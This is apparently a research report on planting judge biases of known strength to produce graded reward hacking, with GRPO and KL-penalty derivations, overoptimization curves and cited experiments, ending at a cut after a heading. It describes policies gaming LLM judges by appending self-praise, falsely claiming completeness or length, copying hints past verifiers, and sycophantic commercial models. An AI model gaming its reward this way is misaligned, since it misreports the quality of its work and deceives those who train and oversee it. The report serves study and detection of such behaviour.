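# Planting judge biases of known strength to produce graded reward hacking

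## What a planted preference is and what a graded label requires

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system that learns from a score finds ways to raise the score without getting better at the underlying task. Language models are prone to it because, after a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A program can check the results for arithmetic or code, but no such program exists for medical advice or explanations of scientific ideas. Developers therefore often use a second language model to score these answers, and it may reward things that have little to do with their quality.

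Some researchers now cause this failure on purpose. They give the scoring model a known preference of known strength, train another model on its scores, and record when that model starts to exploit the preference and how far it goes. Such runs can help test detectors, which are methods that try to tell from a model's outputs, training logs or internal activations whether it hacks its reward. The simplest test sorts models into hacked and clean. Planted preferences might allow a finer test that grades models by how much they hack.

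### From a judge's score to a changed policy

The scoring model is called the judge, and the model in training is the policy. A judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the criteria for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature: ten points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, nine for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat, and four for noting that a pH value should be reported with the measurement temperature. The judge marks each criterion yes or no. If these three made up the whole rubric, an answer that met the first two would earn 19 of 23 points, a reward of 0.83. The policy receives only that number for the entire answer, with no indication of which sentences earned the points.

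Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way of turning such numbers into training. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), and the training program compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy moves away from its starting distribution.

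Four answers with rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 have an average reward of 0.6 and advantages of −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82, so training pushes the policy away from the weakest answer. If experimenters alter the judge to add a bonus of α = 0.5 whenever an answer praises itself, and the weakest answer ends with "This response fully meets every requirement," its reward rises to 0.9. The group average rises to 0.725 and the advantages become 1.61, −1.15, −0.23 and −0.23. Training now makes only the worst answer more likely, including its closing sentence.

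This judge, which gives a bonus for self-praise, is the running example. Its preference for self-praise is the planted preference, and α is the size of the bonus. The judge's score before the bonus is the clean score, which stands in for real quality. The clean score plus the bonus is the proxy reward, which the policy trains on. Self-praise is a shortcut when it earns reward without improving the answer.

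GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the planted preference teaches the policy something only on prompts where some answers in the group praise themselves and others do not. If all four answers praised themselves, each would gain 0.5, the average would rise by 0.5, and the bonus would cancel out. If none did, there would be no bonus. *RePO* (2025) notes more generally that when every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. If the policy never praises itself, training cannot reinforce self-praise, however large α is.

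### How ordinary preferences become shortcuts

Judges have preferences that nobody planted. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these biases from errors a judge makes because it cannot do the arithmetic. A judge is biased if its verdict shifts with a feature that has no bearing on quality. All their examples use the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, which a biased judge may favor when the response is longer ("After detailed examination of the decimal values..."), sounds confident ("Undoubtedly"), or agrees with a user who already believes the claim.

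To measure judge biases, researchers took pairs of answers in which humans had preferred one. They added a feature, such as length or confident wording, to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts flipped. Across 18 judges, length flipped between about 11% and 74% of these verdicts, and confident wording flipped between 6% and 68%.

A bias of this kind causes one wrong comparison in a single verdict, but in training it affects the policy's rewards thousands of times. Padding an answer or adding "undoubtedly" is usually easier than improving its content. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the exploitation of surface features the most common form of reward hacking in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

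Keywords and flattery have both reached commercial products through reward signals. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that one of OpenAI's reward signals scored answers with words like "goblin" and "gremlin" above otherwise similar answers. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. That update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

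Judges can also favor self-praise without anyone planting that preference. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe a training run in which the policy first imitated answers from a larger model that had been told to maximize its rubric score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the policy said that the derivation was complete, factual and at least 7,000 words long, and the judge gave it a perfect 1.0. A differently prepared policy wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, the run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

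### Why natural cases make poor test material

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that over the set of all stochastic policies this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any judge is hackable in that sense, so a practical definition has to identify whether hacking occurs in a particular run. The working definition here is that reward hacking is happening when, over the course of a run, the proxy reward rises while real quality stalls or falls.

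That definition requires a view of real quality, which ordinary training doesn't provide, so researchers substitute a better judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions against a cheap judge and had a stronger one, at twenty times the price, regrade it every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. That is good evidence of hacking, since a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve and could not make one curve fall while the other rose. But a fixed bias would change the size of the gap, which grew from 29 to 44 points. They therefore did not interpret that size, because some unknown part of it is ordinary disagreement between the two judges. They do compare gaps between runs, which is a more modest use. Not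 being able to interpret the size is a serious limitation for a graded label, which is meant to measure how much hacking there is.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring the amount of reward hacking. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. However, they describe the panel as a stronger reference and "not ground truth".

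*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three obstacles. One is hidden quality, and another is that a real judge has many biases at once. If a policy's answers grow longer, more confident and more flattering together, any of those traits may be earning the reward. Small changes in the set-up can also bring out a different bias. In *OPD Before RL*, for example, the policy learned to submit outlines instead of answers when the explicit instruction to maximize the score was dropped from the first stage of training.

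The remaining obstacle is that nobody knows when the hacking began. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the goblins. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Such dates record when people noticed the problem, so they can't be used to check whether a detector would have raised the alarm at the right training step.

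Planting a preference addresses all three obstacles, at least in principle. The experimenters log the clean score and the bonus separately, choose the single feature that earns the bonus, and can compute the onset, which is the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold. CHERRL, an environment built by Wang, Hao and colleagues, uses one judge for the clean score and another that detects only the planted feature. The first judge keeps any natural biases it had, so the clean score can itself be wrong even though it serves as the reference for quality.

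### Dose, uptake and damage

"How much does this policy hack?" has at least three answers, and they are easy to confuse.

The planted dose is the bonus size α and the number of training steps, both set by the experimenters. The realised dose is how much the policy adopted the shortcut. It can be measured as prevalence, the share of responses that show the shortcut, or in units of reward, as the gap between proxy reward and clean score. If each response gets either the full bonus or none, the average gap equals α times prevalence, so the two measures can rank policies in different orders when the policies trained with different bonuses. The harm is the loss in quality, best measured by how far the policy's clean score falls below that of a control policy trained equally long without the bonus.

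Here are three invented policies, each after 400 steps against a self-praising judge.

| Policy | Bonus size α | Prevalence | Proxy minus clean score | Loss per affected response | Average quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The policies rank, from most to least, C, B, A by planted dose; A, B, C by realised dose; and B, C, A by harm. Ordinary behaviour can produce these different orders. Policy A adds a sentence of self-praise to nearly every answer and otherwise does its work. Policy B has begun to replace the content with praise. Policy C had the largest incentive but seldom praised itself at the outset, so training had little to reinforce. Policy A uses the shortcut more than either of the others, but it may not count as hacking under the working definition if its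 clean score is still rising.

A detector that ranks A highest is therefore right about prevalence and wrong about harm, so whoever designs a test has to decide beforehand which of the two the detector should rank by. Harm is also the hardest to determine. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports results for one of the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. Judges with the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate.

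### What a scale needs

For a hacked/clean label, experimenters need two groups of policies that clearly differ. To get a graded label from planted preferences, they would have to infer a policy's level of hacking from its dose, for example by classing a policy trained for 400 steps at α = 0.5 as a moderate case. This inference holds only if the response to dose is monotone, the intermediate levels are stable, repeated runs agree, and the scale transfers to other models and features.

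A scale is monotone if a larger bonus produces more exploitation at a fixed training time, and longer training does not produce less at a fixed bonus. Flat stretches between bonus sizes count against a scale, as dips do. If α = 0.5 and α = 1.0 both end at 95% prevalence, they represent the same level.

A curve can pass that test and still have no usable intermediate values. Suppose prevalence rises from 5% to 95% within fifteen steps. Yang and colleagues evaluated their policies every 20 steps and Mahmoud's group every 25, so checkpoints at either spacing could miss the whole rise, and a checkpoint that happened to catch 50% would get that label only because of when it was saved. Experimenters need doses at which prevalence levels off at an intermediate value, or at least rises slowly compared with the interval between checkpoints.

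Prevalence also varies by chance, because GRPO samples its answers at random and two runs with identical settings begin to differ almost at once. Suppose α = 0.3 gives 30% prevalence on average and α = 0.5 gives 50%. The dose identifies the level if repeat runs scatter by five points around those averages, but not if they scatter by twenty-five. A single run at each dose can't show this scatter, so it takes several runs per dose to compare it with the difference between the averages.

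Transfer is the most demanding requirement. The same α may not be the same dose on two judges, because the bonus is added to each judge's existing preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of the judges it tested favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones, so a planted bonus for length would strengthen the bias of the first three and counteract Claude's. Policies also differ in how readily they produce a given feature. A detector that does well on one planted feature may have learned only that feature. For example, one that searches for phrases such as "meets every requirement" could grade the self-praising policies perfectly and give every long-winded policy a zero.

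## What theory predicts when the bonus grows

Suppose experimenters train three policies against the judge that rewards self-praise, with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and change nothing else. Fairly simple mathematics predicts how the policies should differ, and the prediction depends mostly on two training settings unrelated to the judge, which are the strength of the KL penalty and whether the algorithm divides rewards by their spread. With a strong enough penalty, each policy should settle at a different rate of self-praise, which is what a graded label needs. Without a penalty, all three should end up praising themselves in nearly 100% of responses and differ only in when they reach that rate.

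### Where a policy settles under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL

The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

Calculus gives the best policy in a few lines, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets them out. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. That happens when the quantity

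reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

is the same for every response. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

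Now add the planted preference. Assume that self-praise is unrelated to clean quality, so that answers with and without it have the same distribution of clean scores. The clean scores then contribute the same factor to both groups of answers, and only the bonus separates them:

final odds of self-praise = starting odds × exp(α/β)

The odds are the prevalence divided by one minus the prevalence, so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If a policy starts there with a penalty of β = 0.1, for example, a bonus of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises prevalence to 17%. A bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148 and raises prevalence to 60%. A bonus of 1.0 multiplies them by 22,000, and just over 99.5% of answers then contain self-praise.

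These three levels are easy to tell apart only because the assumed β suits the bonuses. Going from 10% prevalence to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in the odds. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so α has to rise by 4.4β, which here means from 0.24 to 0.68. Nearly all the useful intermediate levels lie in that window, which narrows as β falls. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that value the window is 0.0044 wide, and bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 are all far beyond it. The dose is the ratio α/β, so a bonus of 0.5 can't be called moderate or large until β is known.

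Self-praise may also take up room that the answer needed, which lowers the clean score. If it lowers the score by c, the formula contains α − c in place of α. With c = 0.2, the bonus of 0.5 acts like 0.3 and yields a prevalence of 17% instead of 60%. If c exceeds α, prevalence falls below its starting level. If c equals α, prevalence doesn't change, however small β is, because responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions. A judge's natural dislike of self-praise is subtracted from α in the same way.

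The formula's prediction for the level of hacking depends on the feature being "unrelated to clean quality," which is a stricter condition than answers with and without the feature having the same average quality. The exponential gives most of the weight to the best answers, so it favors a feature whose answers vary more in quality. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 among self-praising answers and 0.20 among the rest, with equal averages. At β = 0.1, that difference in spread helps self-praise as much as an extra bonus of 0.11 would.

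The other is that the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the starting policy praises itself in 0.02% of its answers to half of the prompts and in 1.98% of its answers to the other half, the average is still 1%, but the three bonuses now give average prevalences of 15%, 39% and 91%. This flatter curve could help in building a scale, but a policy with an intermediate average need not be hacking moderately on any prompt. The 39%, for example, consists of 3% on one half of the prompts and 75% on the other.

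The formula also gives the best of all possible distributions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that when β is small and training cannot reach the ideal policy, it tends instead towards policies that produce only a few different outputs. For a planted preference, the formula is therefore least reliable at strong doses, where a policy might collapse onto a few stock answers instead of adding praise to its usual ones.

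### Without a penalty, the bonus sets the pace

Some runs leave out the KL penalty altogether. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens then in a stripped-down model, where a policy chooses among a few outcomes and training adjusts one number per outcome in very small steps. For any two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

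(probability of i × advantage of i) − (probability of j × advantage of j)

The advantage here is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each outcome's probability multiplies its update, so an outcome gains faster as it becomes more common.

The equation simplifies when there are only two outcomes, self-praising and plain answers of equal clean quality. If p is the prevalence of self-praise and α is the bonus, the advantages are α(1 − p) and −αp, and the log-odds of self-praise rise at the rate 2αp(1 − p). That rate is positive at every prevalence between 0 and 100%, so prevalence doesn't settle at an intermediate level. The bonus only multiplies the speed, so a policy trained at α = 1.0 passes through the same prevalences as one trained at α = 0.5, in half the time.

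Solving the equation for a starting prevalence of 1% gives these values, in arbitrary units of training time.

| Bonus α | Prevalence at time 100 | Prevalence at time 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 99.5% |
| 1.0 | 98.8% | 99.8% |

An experiment stopped at time 100 would show a textbook dose-response curve, but by time 300 all three policies would hack almost all the time. Intermediate levels of hacking would then be available only from the early checkpoints.

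Most of the time passes before the feature becomes common. At α = 0.5, the policy needs about 95 units to climb from 1% to 10% and 27 more to reach 90%. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 units to reach 10%, then the same 27 to reach 90%. In this model, a feature that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to take off. Raising the bonus from the smallest of the three values to the largest does not fully offset that delay.

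A cost c again reduces α to α − c. Prevalence rises toward 100% if the result is positive and falls toward zero if it is negative. When the bonus is close to the cost, a small error in estimating the cost can therefore reverse the prediction.

Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective. Adding it to the two-outcome model gives

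rate of change of log-odds = 2p(1 − p) × [α − β × (current log-odds − starting log-odds)]

The second term in the brackets grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the policy stops moving when the log-odds have risen by α/β, the optimum derived above. The equation also shows that the policy approaches this level slowly if the feature is rare. A KL penalty creates intermediate levels, but a run has to last long enough to reach them.

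An experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives some support for the runaway dynamics. They trained policies in a grid with four equally good regions. With GRPO, the policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an added term that encourages exploration. By the same logic, a policy with several ways to praise itself may settle on whichever phrase was slightly more common early in training. A detector that checks only for the phrase from one run could then miss the same planted preference in another.

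### What GRPO's division does to the bonus

Both models so far use the reward without rescaling it, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A larger bonus raises the reward of self-praising answers, but it also increases the standard deviation, which cancels part of the gain. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO's objective differs from those of two closely related algorithms in how it treats this standard deviation. One of them, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

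Take a group in which a share p of the answers praise themselves, and let σ be the standard deviation of the clean scores. If clean scores and self-praise are unrelated within the group, their variances add up. The clean scores contribute σ². The bonus, which is α for a share p of the answers and zero for the others, contributes α²p(1 − p). The gap in average advantage between self-praising and plain answers, which is what pushes the policy towards self-praise, is then

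α / √(σ² + α²p(1 − p))

The next table gives the results for a group of eight answers, one of which praises itself, so p = 1/8. Both values of σ are illustrative assumptions.

| Bonus α | Gap without division | Gap with division, σ = 0.2 | Gap with division, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.34 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.59 | 2.99 |

At σ = 0.2, more than tripling the bonus does not quite double the push. The push cannot exceed 1/√(p(1 − p)), about 3.02 here, however large the bonus. When all the answers to a prompt have similar clean scores, as in the last column, even the smallest bonus brings the push close to that limit, so all three bonuses produce nearly the same push.

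The gap reaches its ceiling when the judge rewards only self-praise. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) works out this case for rewards of 0 and 1. If one answer in eight is rewarded, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, a gap of 3.02. The ceiling is higher for features that are rarer within a group. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantage nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. With one self-praising answer in 64 and σ = 0.2, the three bonuses give gaps of 1.47, 2.39 and 4.25. When half the answers are self-praising, the gaps are closer together, at 1.20, 1.56 and 1.86. Bonus size should therefore matter most while the policy is still learning the shortcut and less once it uses the shortcut regularly.

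Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested an extreme version of this cancellation. Wang trained language model agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. Early in training, all attempts in a group often failed. Rewards within such a group then differed mainly because of the predictions, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled these small differences up to full size. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward. The largest advantages were about 7 to 9 at all three weights, with no trend, and all three policies ended with success rates of 1% or less. In such runs, agents learned to predict almost perfectly but accomplished nothing. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of runs without the extra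 reward.

This is good causal evidence that the division can erase the effect of a coefficient. It doesn't show that α is irrelevant in a rubric judge, because the cancellation is complete only if the extra reward supplies nearly all the differences within a group. Clean rubric scores usually vary, and when they do, α keeps some influence. The size of that influence depends on σ, which changes from prompt to prompt and may shrink as the policy's answers become more alike. Wang's software also computed the standard deviation over as many as 200 individual steps, which allows much larger advantages than a group of eight answers does.

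A judge's random errors also add to the spread. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that the division magnifies differences between tightly clustered scores, including differences that are pure noise. In its experiments with a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. On mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, leaving it out had little effect. Experimenters who want α to act as an adjustable dose have a similar reason to leave out the division.

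The division also changes the predicted timing. While self-praise is so rare that a group of eight contains at most one example, learning speed is roughly proportional to the gap in the table. Without the division, onset should take 3.3 times as long at α = 0.3 as at α = 1.0. With the division and σ = 0.2, it should take only 1.9 times as long. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues observed onsets at these two bonuses that differed by a factor of 1.9 for one planted preference and 1.2 for another. The match at 1.9 is partly luck, since σ and the group size are assumptions here.

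The original form of GRPO applies the KL penalty outside the division, so dividing the reward by a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same effect on the optimum as making β five times smaller. In the earlier example, β = 0.1 would act like 0.02. A bonus of 0.3 would then multiply the odds by e¹⁵ instead of e³, and the policy meant to stop at 17% would go to almost 100%. This calculation assumes large groups and a constant σ, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But it suggests that experimenters who choose β from the simple formula and then train with GRPO could easily overshoot every intermediate level they planned.

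### How hacking can feed its own growth

A planted bonus gives extra reward for the shortcut. Many judges have a simpler flaw and accept some worthless answers as correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case for an automatic checker, or verifier, that gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to every other answer. They call an accepted but incorrect answer a hack. Training generally changes the proportions of hacks and correct answers, even though both earn the same reward.

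Their analysis divides all answers into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group there is a direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. Call these directions s_G, s_H and s_N. Let v be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks. Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises v, which works out as

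v(1 − v) × [(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)]

The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer grow to the extent that this movement lines up with s_H − s_G, the direction that favours hacks over correct answers. Multiplying the two gives the growth rate:

v(1 − v) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|²]

The dot is a product that is positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they roughly oppose. Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also make hacks more likely relative to correct ones. For example, learning to sound thorough may make a policy even more likely to claim thoroughness. Leakage is negative if learning the task moves the policy away from hacks. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It comes from the hacks that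 the policy already produces, since each one earns reward and so moves the parameters towards producing more hacks.

Hack bias is proportional to q, so growth can reinforce itself. More hacks among the accepted answers strengthen the pull towards hacks, which produces still more of them. However, the three directions change as the policy learns, so growth now does not guarantee growth later. The derivation also assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps (gradient flow). Real training estimates the gradient from samples and takes finite steps, often with a KL penalty.

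Moya and colleagues first tested the equation on a small artificial problem with eight prompts, where they could compute everything exactly. In their main set-up, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the hacked share should initially grow if it is above 25% and shrink if it is below. When the hacked share started at 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved for a while and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start, although the verifier's reward kept rising. A modest difference in the starting policy can therefore determine whether hacking takes over.

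The starting share alone doesn't determine whether or when correctness falls. In another comparison, all the policies began with a hacked share of 30%, and only the features of the rejected answers differed, which gave initial leakages of +1, −1 and −3. Correctness began to fall early at +1 and later at −1, and it never fell at −3. This complicates a graded scale, because two policies with the same measured hacking and the same judge can later have different outcomes, for reasons that don't show in their accepted answers.

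The equation contains no α, but the paper's simplest example shows how a bonus would fit in. The example has one prompt and one adjustable number for each group of answers, as in the model that Sinha and colleagues use. Without a bonus, the hacked share grows exactly when hacks are more common than correct answers. With a bonus, plain correct answers might earn 1, self-praising incorrect answers 1.5 and all others nothing. If the policy starts at 49% correct, 1% self-praising and 50% rejected, the hacked share falls at first, because the policy has so many more correct answers to learn from. It starts to rise only when hardly any rejected answers are left. A late onset may therefore be due less to a small bonus than to how much honest improvement was still available.

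A KL penalty restrains this growth, but the general guarantee is weak. For a policy that starts at the reference distribution, Moya and colleagues prove that the KL term cannot exceed (1 − v)/β, where v is the initial acceptance. They also prove that the probability of a hack can change by at most the square root of half the KL term. With v = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this second limit is 1.58, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points with the same v would require β = 25. The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction.

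They then tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules and write out the resulting twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other ten contained at least one error, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first taught the model by example to solve the task and to copy the hint. They then trained it further on two different mixtures of examples to make two starting policies, N20 and N40, each named for the percentage of its examples that the verifier would reject. The N20 mixture was 40% correct answers, 40% hacks and 20% rejected answers. For N40, the shares were 30%, 30% and 40%.

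Each policy then went through 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows averages on test prompts.

| Starting mixture | Accepted answers, start → end | Correct answers, start → end | Hacked share, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| N20 | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |
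| N40 | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |

After only 320 training answers, the policies had nearly stopped solving the task, although the verifier rewarded solving it and copying the hint equally. In N40, all five seeds moved in the same direction on all three measures. This is strong evidence that hacking can grow without any extra reward, even with the noise and finite steps of real training.

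It is much weaker as a dose-response experiment. The test used 32 prompts with four answers each, and the two starting shares correspond to 63 hacks among 103 accepted answers and 50 among 89. A five-percentage-point difference is well within chance for samples of that size. The authors also point out that changing the mixture changes the directions in which the model learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial hacked share. Both policies started with more hacks than correct answers and ended close to 100%. This experiment didn't test whether a language model that started at 10% would have recovered, as the policy in the artificial problem did.

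## Varying the amount of optimization: overoptimization curves and best-of-n selection

The size of the bonus determines how much a shortcut raises the score. Experimenters can also keep the judge fixed and vary how much they optimize against it, either by training for longer or by sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Research on varying the amount of optimization predates rubric judges with planted preferences, and has found both smooth curves and sudden jumps.

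### Smooth curves in the first scaling laws

In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimize against an imperfect reward model (a language model trained to give each answer a single score) before real quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on such labels, optimized policies against these smaller models, and used the gold model to track quality. The flaws of the smaller models came from their size and limited data, so nobody knew which features they overvalued.

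The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the gold score set to zero at the start, it followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Gao and colleagues call the coefficients α and β, but this report calls them a and b to avoid confusion with the bonus and the KL penalty. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it erodes. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL.

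The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). The formula then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. Larger models had a smaller b, while a stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, but less regularly, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

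Later work extended these curves. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), it predicts their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out the role of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in real quality grows roughly as

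√(the smaller of log M and K)

Past K ≈ log M, optimization doesn't improve real quality and may reduce it. Squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments that trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But it describes errors that come from too little data, and a planted bonus stays the same size however much data the judge has seen, so the formula can't convert α into a level of hacking.

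The smooth curves are encouraging for a graded scale, but they average over many prompts and many unknown flaws. The average could look smooth even if a policy adopted ten shortcuts abruptly at different times. The gold score also rises and then falls, so it takes most of its values twice and can't serve as the grade by itself.

### Sudden shifts in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward flaws that they had chosen themselves. They trained small neural networks, not language models, in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They built nine proxy rewards across these simulations, each distorting the true reward in a known way. For instance, one traffic proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short average commutes. They mainly varied the size of the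 network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, but also tried longer training, more precise actions and more accurate observations.

Under five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In the traffic task, smaller networks let cars merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the cars on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were public signs of infection. This kept both infections and restrictions low on average but caused political damage, which the proxy did not measure.

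The traffic result shows that a known flaw and a finely adjustable setting don't guarantee intermediate levels of reward hacking. It doesn't imply that the prevalence of self-praise must jump, because a policy can praise itself in any share of its answers, whereas blocking a ramp has few halfway versions.

The curve for a given flaw also depends on which kind of optimization the experimenters increase. In Riverraid, varying only network size did no harm under one proxy, but longer training under the same proxy eventually lowered the true reward. In the traffic environment, more precise actions lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, so the drop would not have been visible from the training reward alone.

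Pan and colleagues turned their policies into a test for detectors. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous based on its true reward. They discarded the ambiguous policies and kept 74, of which 38 were problematic. This gave a clean two-way label but removed the cases that a graded label would need most.

### Best-of-n selection as a dial

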